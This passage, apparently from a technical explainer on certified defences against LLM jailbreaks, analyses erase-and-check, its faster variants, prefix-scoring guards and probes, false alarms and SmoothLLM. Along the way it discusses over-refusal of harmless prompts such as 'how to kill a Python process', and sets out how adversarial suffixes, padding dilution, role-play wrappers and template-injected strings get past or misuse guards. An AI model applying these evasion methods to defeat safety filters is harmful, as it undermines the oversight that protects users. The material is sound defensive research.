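A defender can limit the length of the whole prompt instead. If a service accepts at most 50 tokens, setting $d = 50$ covers any single inserted block that fits and takes at most 1,276 calls, or about four seconds with DistilBERT. That limit might suit a search box, but it would make a general chatbot useless. If the service accepts long prompts, anyone can run up its costs by sending long harmless ones, because each triggers the full number of checks.

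### Checking every substring

Kumar and colleagues suggest reducing the number of filter calls as future work. Their faster variants skip some of the checks and lose the guarantee, but other ways of reducing calls keep it. The ones described here are derived from the same argument as Theorem 1, not taken from published results.

In suffix mode, the defender can drop the limit on suffix length by checking every prefix of the text. This takes $n$ calls for an $n$-token prompt, so a 2,000-token prompt needs 2,000 calls, compared with 21 for a guarantee that covers suffixes of up to 20 tokens.

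The same idea covers text on both sides of the request. Suppose the attacker sends $\alpha + P + \beta$, with gibberish before and after. However long the two pieces are, $P$ is still a contiguous stretch of what arrives. A procedure that checks every contiguous substring will therefore check $P$ at some point, after at most

$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

calls. This is 666 for the 36-token example. Insertion mode with two blocks needs thousands of calls for the same example and covers only 20 tokens on each side. What the substring check gives up is protection against a block in the middle of the request, since no contiguous stretch then equals $P$. A defender could run the substring check and ordinary insertion mode together, for fewer than 1,200 calls.

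For a 2,000-token prompt, the substring check takes 2,001,000 calls, which is still far too many. The defender can reduce this number in two ways. The first is to go back to a limit of $d$ tokens on each side and check the prompt after every combination of deleting up to $d$ tokens from the front and up to $d$ from the end. That takes at most $(d+1)^2$ calls, or 441 for $d = 20$, whatever the length of the prompt.

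Alternatively, the defender can cover any amount of added text, but only for harmful requests up to a set length. The longest request in AdvBench has 33 tokens. Checking every stretch of up to 33 tokens in a 2,000-token prompt takes 65,472 calls, each on a very short text. An attacker can get past the limit by wording the request at greater length, but they would have to write it so that no part within the limit is recognizably harmful, which is harder than pasting in more filler. All these schemes show the filter many fragments of innocent prompts, so false alarms may become a problem before the number of calls does.

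### Scoring every beginning in one pass

Running a filter separately on each beginning of a prompt repeats much of the work, because each beginning contains all the shorter ones. A filter can avoid this repetition if it uses a causal language model, the kind behind chatbots, in which the internal state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. With a small classifier applied to the state at every token, one pass through the prompt classifies every beginning. DistilBERT can't do this, because its state at each token also depends on the tokens that follow.

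Let $s_t(X)$ be the guard's harm score after the first $t$ tokens of $X$, and suppose the guard flags a prompt if any of these scores reaches a threshold. Adding a suffix $\alpha$ can't change the scores within $P$, so

$$\max_{t} s_t(P + \alpha) \;\ge\; \max_{t \le |P|} s_t(P).$$

If the guard flags the bare request, it also flags the request followed by any suffix. This guarantee doesn't depend on an erase length, and the guard reads the prompt only once. The same holds for any alarm that depends only on the tokens read so far and that later tokens can't cancel. As with erase-and-check, the tokens of $P$ must stay the same when the full prompt is tokenized. This certificate, too, is an inference from how causal models work, not a published result.

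Similar guards already exist, mostly to check a model's answer as the model writes it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) uses this property to judge every prefix of a response in a single pass. When comparing such guards, *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts a text as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point, which is the maximum rule above.

Guards usually classify a prompt as a whole, since all of it is available before the model starts to answer. The streaming guard in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) scores every token of a response, but its developers trained it to classify a prompt only at the marker that closes the user's message. By then the guard has also processed the attacker's suffix, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

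If a guard gives its verdict only after a closing marker, a defender could place that marker after each prefix of the prompt in turn. Causal models can reuse stored computation for earlier tokens, so each verdict would take one short extra step instead of a new pass over the prefix. A 2,000-token prompt would take one full pass and 2,000 short steps.

*PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, comes closer. It attaches a classifier to the internal states of the model that it protects, can score the positions in a prompt in parallel, and can take the maximum. On a model with 122 billion parameters it added between 0.82% and 2.26% to the running time. Three details decide whether the suffix guarantee would hold:

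- To save time, the developers' tests scored only every tenth token. The end of the request could then fall between two scored positions, so a defender would have to score them all.
- One of the three versions first pools information from the entire prompt, which lets a suffix affect the result. The other two look only backwards.
- For prompts, the published accuracy figures use the score at the end of the prompt, not the maximum. They don't show how often the maximum rule would raise false alarms.

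The closest production system may be at Google. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes (small classifiers that run on a model's internal states) on prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. A probe that averages its scores over all tokens is easy to dilute. For example, if a 16-token request averages 3 and the attacker adds 84 tokens that average −1, the overall score drops below zero. Several of their probes use maximums instead. One takes the highest token score from each of its parts and adds these up. Another averages the scores in each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. Adding text at the end can't lower either result.

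Kramár and colleagues chose maximums to stop harmful content from getting lost in long prompts, and they don't present them as a certificate. Their findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. They also recommend passing uncertain cases to a language model, but it reads the whole prompt, and a suffix might fool it. The guarantee then covers only requests that score high enough on their own for the probe to flag them without using the language model.

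They report that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks tailored to the defence. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which covers only text added after the request. An attacker can still change the request or put something before it.

Judging every beginning also lowers accuracy. *SentGuard* (2026), which checks responses sentence by sentence, reports that guards that decide at each token give unstable verdicts and frequent false alarms because they act on fragments. Training can help. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probes in a way that allowed the probes to confidently label a beginning harmless if only the text after it makes it harmful.

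Text inserted before a harmful request remains a problem for all these guards, because every later state depends on it. To cover text inserted both before and after the request, the guard would have to restart at each token. For an $n$-token prompt, this takes $n$ passes, whereas the substring check takes $n(n+1)/2$ calls. If the defender also assumes that requests have at most 33 tokens, each pass can stop after 33. The guard would then read about 66,000 tokens for a 2,000-token prompt, compared with about 79 million for insertion mode with $d = 20$.

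## Faster versions that give up the guarantee

Erase-and-check becomes very slow when the added text can be anywhere in the prompt, so Kumar and colleagues propose three faster versions, RandEC, GreedyEC and GradEC. All three skip some of the deletions that Theorem 1 relies on, and the evidence for them comes mostly from tests.

The tests used the DistilBERT filter and GCG-style suffixes of up to 20 tokens. The search for each suffix starts from a row of placeholder tokens. Each round tries a batch of single-token replacements chosen using the filter's gradients and keeps the one that moves the filter's output furthest towards "safe". Without a defence, the filter missed every request that carried a 20-token suffix.

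### RandEC: a random share of the checks

RandEC runs the filter on the full text and a random sample of the shortened versions, and flags the prompt if the filter labels any of them harmful. With $d = 20$ and a sampling ratio of 0.3, it checks 6 of the 20 shortened versions, so it makes 7 filter calls instead of 21. At that ratio, it caught more than 90% of the attacked prompts and took less than 0.03 seconds per prompt.

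The rate that can be proved is much lower. The original request $P$ is one of the 20 shortened versions, and a suffix might make the filter answer "safe" on all the others. RandEC then catches the attack only if $P$ is in the sample, which happens 30% of the time. For a sampling ratio $r$ and any suffix of 1 to $d$ tokens,

$$\Pr[\text{RandEC flags } P + \alpha] \ge r\,f(P).$$

Halving the sample halves this floor.

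RandEC did better than 30% in the tests because the filter must have recognised several versions of a typical prompt. If it would flag $m$ of the 20, a sample of 6 includes at least one of them with probability $1 - \binom{20-m}{6}/\binom{20}{6}$:

| Versions the filter would flag | Chance that RandEC catches the prompt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 4 | 79% |
| 6 | 92% |

So we would expect a detection rate just above 90% if the filter flagged about six versions of each prompt. That is plausible, because these suffixes stop working once enough of their tokens are removed. The search tested only complete suffixes, so it did not favor those whose first few tokens already fool the filter. An attacker who knew about RandEC could search for such suffixes. If the first three tokens were enough, and every longer piece of the suffix also worked, the filter would flag only the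 versions with zero, one or two suffix tokens left, and detection would fall to 68%.

Because the sample is random, an attacker can also resend the same prompt until it gets through, as with the Llama 2 filter. The defender could use a secret key to fix the sample for each prompt, but the attacker could still get a new sample by changing one suffix token.

The full procedure takes little compute in suffix mode, so a shortcut would be more useful against scattered tokens. But the guarantee is very weak there. The 36-token example from the previous section has about 55 billion shortened versions, and if RandEC checked 1,000 of them, its guaranteed chance of including $P$ would be only about 1 in 55 million.

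### GreedyEC: deleting one token at a time

GreedyEC uses the filter's scores as well as its labels. DistilBERT gives each text a harmful score and a safe score that add up to 1, and the higher one decides the label. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Score the full text, and flag it if the harmful score is the higher one.
2. Delete each token in turn, score what remains, and put the token back.
3. Keep the shortened text with the highest harmful score. If its harmful score is now above its safe score, flag the prompt.
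4. Otherwise repeat steps 2 and 3 on the shortened text, up to a set number of rounds.

With nine rounds, GreedyEC caught more than 94% of the attacked prompts and flagged fewer than 4% of safe ones, taking less than 0.06 seconds per prompt. Its steps are the same for every attack mode, so the defender doesn't have to guess where the attacker will add text.

GreedyEC can take more filter calls than the certified procedure when the attack is a suffix. Nine rounds on a 36-token prompt take up to 289 calls, while the certified procedure covers a 20-token suffix with 21. The measured time was still short, probably because a GPU can score many short texts at once. GreedyEC saves calls only when the added text could be somewhere other than the end of the prompt. The certified procedure then takes 531 calls to cover one block anywhere and billions to cover scattered tokens. Kumar and colleagues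 tested GreedyEC only on suffixes.

GreedyEC still has a guarantee against a single added token, wherever the attacker puts it. The first round scores $P$ itself, so the highest score in that round is at least the score of $P$, and GreedyEC flags the prompt whenever the filter would flag $P$. This guarantee is an inference from the algorithm, not a published result.

With two added tokens this no longer works. Suppose the attacker adds "velvet orbit" to the request about the neighbour's lock, and either word alone is enough to fool the filter. The first round might look like this, with invented scores:

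| Token deleted | Harmful score of the rest |
|---|---|
| "velvet" | 0.10 |
| "orbit" | 0.10 |
| "neighbour's" | 0.15 |
| any other word | below 0.10 |

GreedyEC deletes "neighbour's" and never puts it back, so it can't reach the original request. It may still flag "Tell me how to pick my lock", but nothing guarantees that. Erase-and-check would have removed both added words on its second deletion.

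Nine rounds also delete at most nine tokens. When the suffix has 20, at least 11 remain, so GreedyEC never checks $P$. Its success against the longest suffixes therefore came entirely from the filter flagging a partly deleted mixture of request and suffix. That is better evidence of how fragile those suffixes were than of GreedyEC's ability to recover a request. Extra rounds would not fix this, because GreedyEC would still follow a single path of deletions, but raising RandEC's sampling ratio to 1 turns it back into the certified procedure.

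### GradEC: a mask with values between 0 and 1

GradEC treats the choice of deletions as an optimisation problem. It gives each token a mask value $m_i$, where 1 means keep and 0 means delete. There are $2^n$ ways to fill in the mask for an $n$-token prompt, too many to try, so GradEC also allows values in between. It multiplies each token's embedding $\omega_i$, the vector that represents the token inside the filter, by its mask value and looks for

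$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \text{Loss}\big(f(m_1\omega_1, \dots, m_n\omega_n),\ \text{harmful}\big).$$

The loss falls as the filter's output gets closer to "harmful". Because the mask values are continuous, the procedure can compute which direction to move each one to lower the loss. It sets $m_i = 1/(1 + e^{-z_i})$ and adjusts $z_i$, which keeps the mask between 0 and 1.

After each adjustment, GradEC rounds the mask values to 0 or 1 and replaces the deleted tokens with a padding token. It turns the result back into text and runs the filter on it. GradEC flags the prompt if the filter labels any of these texts harmful.

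With 100 iterations, GradEC caught 76% of the attacked prompts and took up to 0.4 seconds, so it was the slowest and least accurate of the shortcuts. Rounding is probably part of the reason. An embedding at 60% strength doesn't correspond to any word, and a mask that the filter labels harmful before rounding can produce a text that it labels harmless afterwards. The optimisation can also get stuck at a mask that no small change improves. Nothing ensures that GradEC tries $P$, so it has no guaranteed minimum detection rate either. Kumar and colleagues don't report how often GradEC flags safe prompts, which matters because it can delete any number of tokens from those too.

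For a 36-token prompt with a 20-token suffix, the options compare as follows:

| Procedure | Maximum filter checks | Detection in tests | Detection proved, if the filter flags $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 1 | 0% | none |
| RandEC, 30% sample | 7 | over 90% | 30% |
| GreedyEC, 9 rounds | 289 | over 94% | none |
| GradEC, 100 iterations | about 100, plus gradient steps | 76% | none |
| Full suffix mode, $d = 20$ | 21 | not needed | 100% |

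For suffixes of this length, the certified procedure is the better choice unless even 21 calls are too many.

### The attacks were aimed at the bare filter

GCG optimised all these suffixes to fool DistilBERT on the complete prompt, without accounting for the deletions. The measured rates therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the shortcuts.

Chen and colleagues' attack on Llama 3 with a perplexity filter succeeded 88% of the time when they optimised it against the whole defended system, but only 8% of the time when they optimised it against the model alone. They tested a different defence, so we can't infer from their result how far the shortcuts' detection rates would fall.

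An attacker could target the whole procedure here too. Against RandEC, they could search for a suffix that lowers the harmful score on every version that still contains part of the suffix, so they wouldn't need to account for which versions RandEC samples. If a 20-token suffix did this, RandEC would catch the prompt only when its sample included $P$. Against GreedyEC, they could run the whole procedure on each candidate suffix. They couldn't use gradients through the deletions, because each token is either deleted or kept, but Chen and colleagues' search did better without gradients than with them.

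A failed attack on RandEC itself would not be very reassuring either. Chen and colleagues found that more than 60% of responses were still refusals under the same attack when the defence altered prompts at random, and they argue that the randomness kept the search from finding attacks that would have succeeded. RandEC's 30% floor is low, but it doesn't depend on the quality of an attacker's search.

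### Weighting tokens by harm

A defender can also leave the prompt whole, score every token in one pass, and combine the scores so that added text has little influence. This addresses dilution, in which surrounding text makes a harmful instruction harder for a guard to detect. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested guards on malicious instructions hidden in legal contracts. Some instructions that a guard flagged when they appeared alone got past it up to 98% of the time inside a document.

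Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, built a probe on the internal states of Falcon-Mamba, a language model that reads text strictly from left to right. The probe averaged its token scores, so adding harmless text easily diluted the result. It still fired with two harmless sentences added to the end of a prompt, but with eight it fired on only 6% of harmful prompts.

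Their fix is a weighted average in which a token counts for more the more harmful it looks:

$$s_{\text{pool}} = \sum_t w_t s_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\tau s_t}}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the harm score of token $t$, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. $\tau = 0$ gives the ordinary average, and a very large $\tau$ gives the maximum. With this weighting, adding up to 256 sentences left the score at 57, far above the alarm threshold of 6.

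Bosco and Srinivasan then optimised suffixes against the probe. A suffix built to evade the plain average cut detection from 100% to zero and raised the attack's success rate from 6.7% to 95%. The harm-weighted version caught all of those prompts. It also caught every prompt when the researchers spent 200 rounds optimising a suffix against its own score. But the harm weighting may not have been necessary, because the plain average also caught all the padded prompts and all the prompts with the first suffix once the researchers reset its threshold to allow 1% false alarms.

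They call the harm-weighted score "dilution-invariant by construction", which is slightly too strong. Harmless tokens get tiny weights, but the weights are never zero. Take one harmful token with a score of 57 and $N$ filler tokens that score 0. The pooled score is then

$$\frac{57}{1 + N e^{-57\tau}}.$$

With $\tau = 1$, the attacker would need about $5 \times 10^{25}$ filler tokens to get below the threshold of 6, which is impossible in practice. With $\tau = 0.1$, about 2,500 would be enough. The protection therefore depends on $\tau$ and on how far the request's score exceeds the filler's.

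Only the maximum is strictly immune to added low scores. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, use this property to detect malicious Android apps. Attackers add harmless-looking code to these apps to hide the malicious part. The detector takes the maximum of each learned feature and passes the results to a final classifier whose score can't fall when its inputs rise. Without that restriction on the classifier, an attacker might still find additions that lower the score. None of the attacks they tried got past the detector.

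Their guarantee covers additions anywhere because the detector encodes each feature of an app separately. In a language model, text placed before a request can still change the scores within the request, whether the probe uses weights or a maximum. Bosco and Srinivasan tested the harm-weighted score only with text added at the end. In a separate experiment on another model, RWKV-6, they wrapped harmful requests in a well-known role-play prompt, and their ordinary probe's detection rate fell from 100% to zero. On Falcon-Mamba, a probe trained on data that included wrapped requests still caught them all, but this result was measured on familiar wrappers and is not a guarantee.

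Padding tests of 256 sentences are also short by current standards. Kramár and colleagues hid harmful requests among whole code repositories, in prompts of up to nearly a million tokens. A probe that averaged its scores missed 99% of the requests. Another, which used weights of the same exponential form but learned them separately from the harm scores, missed 88%. Probes that used maximums missed at most about 5%, but they also flagged between 1% and 82% of long safe prompts, depending on their design and training.

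## False alarms on safe requests

Erase-and-check flags a prompt if any check raises an alarm, so every extra check is another chance to flag a safe request by mistake.

### How the errors add up

Suppose the base filter wrongly flags a safe text with probability $q$, and its errors on different versions of a prompt are independent. After $c$ checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1 - q)^c.$$

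The table uses $q = 0.1\%$ and $d = 20$. The last column gives the error rate per check that would keep the total at 1%.

| Mode and prompt length | Checks | False alarms | Error rate needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix, any length | 21 | 2.1% | 1 in 2,100 |
| One block anywhere, 36 tokens | 531 | 41% | 1 in 53,000 |
| One block anywhere, 396 tokens | 7,731 | over 99.9% | 1 in 770,000 |

A defender would struggle even to confirm the rates in the last column, because the 10,000 harmless prompts that Karne used to set thresholds are too few to measure an error rate of 1 in 53,000.

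The filter's errors are correlated, because the versions of a prompt share most of their words. A word that triggers a false alarm in one version will tend to do so in every version that contains it, and a filter that accepts the full prompt will usually accept it with two words missing. False alarms therefore concentrate on a few prompts. If they coincided completely, 531 checks would flag no more safe prompts than a single check, so the true rate for the 36-token prompt should lie between 0.1% and 41%.

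That range assumes the filter is as accurate on fragments as on whole prompts, which it may not be. But repeated checking can still produce few false alarms. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes harm checks that run periodically while a model writes its answer, and counts a false alarm if any check fires. The most precise version had a false alarm rate near zero on seven standard benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

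### The measured rates

Kumar and colleagues ran erase-and-check on safe prompts with nothing added and counted how many it let through:

| Base filter and mode | Largest $d$ | Checks for an average prompt | Safe prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, suffix | 30 | about 16 | above 97% |
| DistilBERT, suffix | 30 | about 15 | above 98% |
| DistilBERT, insertion | 30 | about 106 | 98.3% |
| DistilBERT, infusion | 6 | about 6,500 | 99.2% |

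These are good results, and they show how inaccurate the independent model can be. At an error rate of 0.1% per check, 6,500 independent checks would have flagged nearly every prompt. DistilBERT's errors are either much rarer than that or heavily clustered, and the totals don't show which.

The DistilBERT test used only 120 safe prompts, so 98.3% means two false alarms and 99.2% means one. That difference is too small to show that infusion mode does better than insertion mode. With two false alarms in 120, the true rate could be almost 6%, at 95% confidence.

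Llama 2's pass rate on safe prompts fell faster as $d$ grew in insertion mode, where the added block can be anywhere, than in suffix mode. It fell faster still with two blocks. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of checks. For a 15-token prompt and $d = 12$, insertion mode makes 115 checks and suffix mode makes 13.

### Teaching the filter about fragments

Kumar and colleagues reduced false alarms differently for each filter. They trained DistilBERT on both complete safe prompts and pieces of them, all labeled "safe". To make pieces that matched the attack mode, they cut off the end of the prompt for suffix mode, removed a contiguous run of tokens for insertion mode, and removed up to three scattered tokens for infusion mode. A defender who changes modes would therefore want to retrain DistilBERT.

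They did not add pieces of harmful prompts, because a piece of a harmful prompt needn't be harmful. For example, "Tell me how to" is a piece of the request about the neighbour's lock. Adding pieces to only one class left far more safe examples than harmful ones, so they repeated the harmful examples and gave the two classes different weights in training. DistilBERT still detected all 120 harmful test requests, so the training did not visibly reduce detection, at least on requests that resembled its training data.

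Llama 2 got no such training. Kumar and colleagues relied instead on rules in its instructions to treat unclear or incomplete requests as "not harmful". An earlier version of the paper suggests that these rules were necessary because Llama 2 often responded to short fragments by asking for clarification, which would otherwise have counted as an alarm.

The same earlier version gives a shorter example instruction without these rules, so its results allow a rough before-and-after comparison. At $d = 20$, the procedure passed 94% of safe prompts, and the filter detected 93% of harmful ones. In the later version, the procedure passed more than 97% of safe prompts, and the filter detected 92% of harmful ones. The new rules appear to have halved the false alarms. Detection fell by one percentage point, which could be due to chance or to the different samples of harmful requests used in the two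 versions.

AdvBench could hardly have shown the filter missing many more harmful requests, because its requests are rarely terse or vague. A capable chatbot would probably answer someone who typed "neighbour's lock, pick, how", but under its instructions, the filter should let such text through, so the guarantee doesn't cover it either. These instructions don't help an attacker who adds gibberish to a clear request, because the procedure still checks the request without the gibberish, even though the full prompt may look unclear.

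### Short prompts on neutral subjects

Kumar and colleagues collected the safe prompts by asking ChatGPT for "100 safe and useful prompts for an LLM" and repeating the process until they had 520, the same number as in AdvBench. Typical topics are solar energy, Halloween traditions, the life of Marie Curie, and the differences between Buddhism and Hinduism.

The prompts are so short that in suffix mode an erase length of 30 deletes most of them completely. The figure for $d = 30$ therefore comes from checking every beginning of a short question. This may not matter much in suffix mode, since a long prompt with 30 tokens missing is still mostly intact.

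Insertion mode is more worrying because the number of checks grows with the prompt's length. If errors were independent, two false alarms in 120 prompts, at 106 checks each, would mean an error rate of about 0.016% per check. At that rate, a 396-token prompt would have about a 71% chance of a false alarm. Correlation between errors should make the real figure lower, but no one has published a measurement for prompts that long.

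The subjects of the prompts also make the task easy. Nearly all the safe prompts are school essay questions, and nearly all the harmful ones are requests to produce something criminal. DistilBERT could have separated the two by topic, or even by opening verb ("describe" versus "create" or "develop"), without learning much about harm. The 120 test prompts came from the same lists, so testing on them would not have revealed this problem.

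### Safe requests with alarming words

Kumar and colleagues assume that any piece of a safe prompt is also safe. This is true of a question about Marie Curie but not of "How do I make sure nobody can pick my neighbour's lock?", because deleting "make sure nobody can" leaves "How do I pick my neighbour's lock?" The filter correctly flags that piece, so erase-and-check blocks a reasonable question. Suffix mode can only remove the end of a prompt, but removing "process" from "How to kill a Python process" still leaves a question about killing a snake.

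The Python question is a common example of over-refusal, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) defines as the rejection of harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. Llama 2 can refuse the question even with its last word intact. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) records a reply in which it declined to explain how to kill "any living being, including a Python process". *Bergeron* (2023) also reports frequent false alarms from Llama 2 when it served as a safety checker for another model. The choice of prompts probably contributed a lot to its pass rate above 97%.

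Researchers measure over-refusal with collections such as XSTest, which consists largely of safe prompts containing words like "kill". Results on ordinary prompts are a poor guide to results on these:

- *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences that refused fewer than 1% of ordinary reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks. On XSTest they raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points over the undefended model.
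- *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compared eleven defences and found over-refusal consistently worse on XSTest than on ordinary chat prompts. Erase-and-check was not among the eleven.

Newer guard models handle such prompts fairly well when given the whole text. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard, Arbiter, wrongly flagged 4.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, and *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a later guard with a lower rate. Because erase-and-check always checks the full prompt, it would wrongly flag at least 4.8% of these prompts with Arbiter as the base filter.

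Nobody appears to have published results for erase-and-check on XSTest or on harder collections such as the one in *EVOREFUSE* (2025), which used an evolutionary search to find safe instructions that models refuse.

The closest evidence on false alarms comes from a small test in *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), which paired each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, a request to plan a fake charity was paired with a request to describe businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. Neither erase-and-check, run with $d = 20$ and Llama Guard as the base filter, nor the other defences tested substantially increased refusals of the harmless requests.

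This is only mildly encouraging. Llama 2, one of the two protected models, already refused more than 60% of the harmless requests without any defence, so a defence had less room to add refusals. The other model, Vicuna, refused 9%, so its result is more informative. Llama Guard is also a lenient filter. When Chao and colleagues compared six programs for recognising successful jailbreaks, it had the lowest false-alarm rate but missed 61% of the harmful cases. With erase-and-check in place, suffixes built against the undefended Vicuna still succeeded for 17% of harmful requests, as one would expect if the filter missed many of those requests even without the suffixes. Chao and colleagues describe the refusal test as a simple sanity check, which seems right.

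### Getting someone else's request blocked

The certificate doesn't protect safe requests from a third party who wants them refused. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) study such attacks in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*. Many applications insert the user's text into a stored template. An attacker who can alter the template, through a software flaw or by tricking the user into installing a malicious one, can add a short string to every request.

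They found such strings with a GCG-based search that started from an openly harmful text and made it shorter and less recognisable while still triggering the guard. Strings of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of safe requests. In one set of experiments, the attack succeeded 99% of the time with the string at the end of the prompt, 94% at the start and 84% at a random place. It also worked better on short requests than on long ones.

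They didn't test erase-and-check, but with the same deterministic filter it can't do better than the filter alone. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full text $X$ as well as on shortened versions, so any string that triggers the filter also triggers erase-and-check. In the earlier notation, $g_d(X) \ge f(X)$ for every text $X$. The attacker can also succeed with a string that triggers the filter only after some tokens are erased.

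How much this matters depends on the application. An attacker with access to someone's templates could do worse things than cause refusals, but refusals are harder to notice than a crash. Zhang and colleagues point to health care and finance as areas where blocked requests could do real damage. Stronger models may also resist the attack better. It succeeded less than 16% of the time against GPT-4o when the attacker had no access to the model's internals.

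### When the added words make the request legitimate

A better filter or better training could remove many of the false alarms. Some would remain even if the filter judged every text perfectly, because the certificate requires them.

Suppose a person types "Tell me how to pick my neighbour's lock. Explain why a chatbot should refuse this." The whole prompt is a harmless question about chatbots, but its first sentence alone is a harmful request that a perfect filter would flag. The second sentence is a suffix of fewer than 20 tokens, and Theorem 1 guarantees that erase-and-check flags the harmful request followed by any such suffix, whether or not the suffix makes sense. Erase-and-check deletes the second sentence, finds the first and flags the prompt.

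Chen and colleagues raise this objection in an appendix to their work on worst-case robustness. Their example is a request for bomb-making instructions followed by "Do not answer this", which may reasonably make the whole prompt benign. They conclude that the certified suffix length should not be too large, and advise defenders to tune their settings accordingly. But if four words can be enough, a defender who wants to cover the usual 20-token attack must already certify against suffixes long enough to change a prompt's meaning.

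The more general modes force more of these errors. Suffix mode erases only words after the request, so the filter still sees "Why do chatbots refuse this question:" in front of it. Insertion mode erases that phrase too. It also erases words in the middle, which caused the false alarm on the question about protecting the neighbour's lock.

One reply is that blocking these prompts is acceptable, because someone who writes "do not answer this" loses nothing when the system doesn't answer. Ignoring such phrases is also safer, since the filter and the chatbot may interpret them differently. If the filter let harmful requests through because they included "do not answer this", attackers would add the phrase to everything and hope that the chatbot answered anyway. Chen and colleagues found that one of their randomized detectors labelled a bomb request with that ending as safe. They cite this as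 evidence that the detector's true robustness is well below its measured 82%, although by the reasoning in their appendix the label might be correct.

The reply is convincing for prompts that say "do not answer this", but less so for prompts where the user needs an answer. A moderator may ask whether a pasted message breaks the rules, a teacher may ask why a question is dangerous, and a translator may want the question in French. With suffix mode and $d = 20$, such requests trigger false alarms mainly when the harmful sentence comes first and the user's own question is short. Users can often avoid this by putting their question first. These false alarms seem tolerable for a service where a missed attack could be very harmful.

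False alarms become much less tolerable as the guarantee covers more inserted text. The substring check described earlier protects against any amount of text before and after a request, so it also flags a whole novel, court judgment or news report if one sentence in it would be harmful as a request on its own. A guarantee against suffixes of any length is only slightly milder, since it ignores everything after the harmful passage.

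A defender might try to reduce false alarms by sending flagged prompts to a second, more careful model that reads the full text and can clear them. That would let the moderator's and the teacher's requests through, but an attacker's suffix would then only have to get past the second model, which the certificate doesn't cover. If a system flags $P$ alone but lets $P + \alpha$ through for some $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens, it has no certificate for $P$ at length $d$, even if letting $P + \alpha$ through is justified. A narrower certificate could cover only meaningless additions, but it would need a formal test for meaninglessness, and attackers can already write suffixes that read like ordinary English.

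## SmoothLLM and its conditional guarantee

Erase-and-check tries to recover the original request by deleting the added tokens. SmoothLLM randomly alters characters throughout the prompt, which is meant to disrupt the attack while keeping the request readable. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) based the method on the observation that randomly changing a tenth of a GCG suffix's characters could bring the attack's success rate below 1%. Unaltered suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2.

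### From one prompt to several answers

The defender picks a number of copies $N$ and a percentage $q$ of characters to alter. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt and randomly alter $q$% of the characters in each.
2. Give every copy to the language model and collect the answers.
3. Have a judge, which can be a simple program, label each answer harmful or harmless.
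4. Take a vote. The result is "harmful" if more than half of the answers are harmful, so a tie counts as harmless.
5. Return a randomly chosen answer that agrees with the vote.

Robey and colleagues alter the characters in one of three ways. With the earlier example of the neighbour's lock and $q = 10$%, each copy gets five alterations:

| Alteration | What happens | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
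| Insert | Random characters go in at random places | Tell m@e how to piDck my neighbour's lo4ck velv(et orbit thuks |
| Swap | Random characters replace existing ones at random places | Tell me hQw to pick my neig%bour's lock vel7et orbiw thXs |
| Patch | Random characters replace one contiguous stretch | Tell me how to pick my neighbour's lock ve#9Lq}orbit thus |

The alterations can fall anywhere in the prompt, including on the request itself.

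SmoothLLM makes $N$ calls however much text the attacker adds. With ten copies, it makes ten calls whether the suffix has 20 tokens or 2,000, while erase-and-check in suffix mode would need 21 and 2,001. But each SmoothLLM call generates a full answer from the main model, whereas each erase-and-check call only runs a small filter. If a filter check takes 1% of the computation of a full answer, as assumed earlier, erase-and-check adds 21% to the computation for the short suffix, while SmoothLLM multiplies it by ten. The user may not notice, since a GPU can process the copies together. On an A100, Vicuna took about 3.6 seconds per prompt with two copies and 4.2 seconds with ten.

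Robey and colleagues compare the defence's ten queries per prompt with GCG's search for a suffix, which takes about 256,000 queries and an hour and a half. This comparison somewhat favours the defence, because an attacker can reuse a suffix once it is found, while the defender must run ten queries instead of one for every prompt from every user.

### What the judge looks for

The last step seems strange at first. If most of the answers are harmful, SmoothLLM returns a harmful one.

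The reason is that the judge in the GCG tests was a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and it labelled any answer without one of them harmful. A soup recipe contains none of these phrases, so this judge would label it harmful, but SmoothLLM has to return it to be useful. The vote is therefore about whether the model answered or refused. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) extend the method in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* and define their judge in exactly those terms.

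If a judge could reliably tell harmful answers from harmless ones, a defender would need the vote less. They could run the model once and block the answer if the judge classified it as harmful, as companies do with output classifiers.

The phrase list also distorted some of the measurements. At $q = 20$%, Llama 2 sometimes replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols. This reply doesn't help an attacker, but the judge counted it as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase. As a result, heavier alteration sometimes appeared to make the defence worse when there were few copies.

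### Attacks that break after $k$ changes

The guarantee for SmoothLLM starts from an assumption about the attack. Let $P$ be the original request and $\alpha$ a suffix that gets a harmful answer to it. For another string $\alpha'$ of the same length, let $d_H(\alpha, \alpha')$ be the number of positions where the two differ, known as the Hamming distance. Robey and colleagues call the suffix $k$-unstable if

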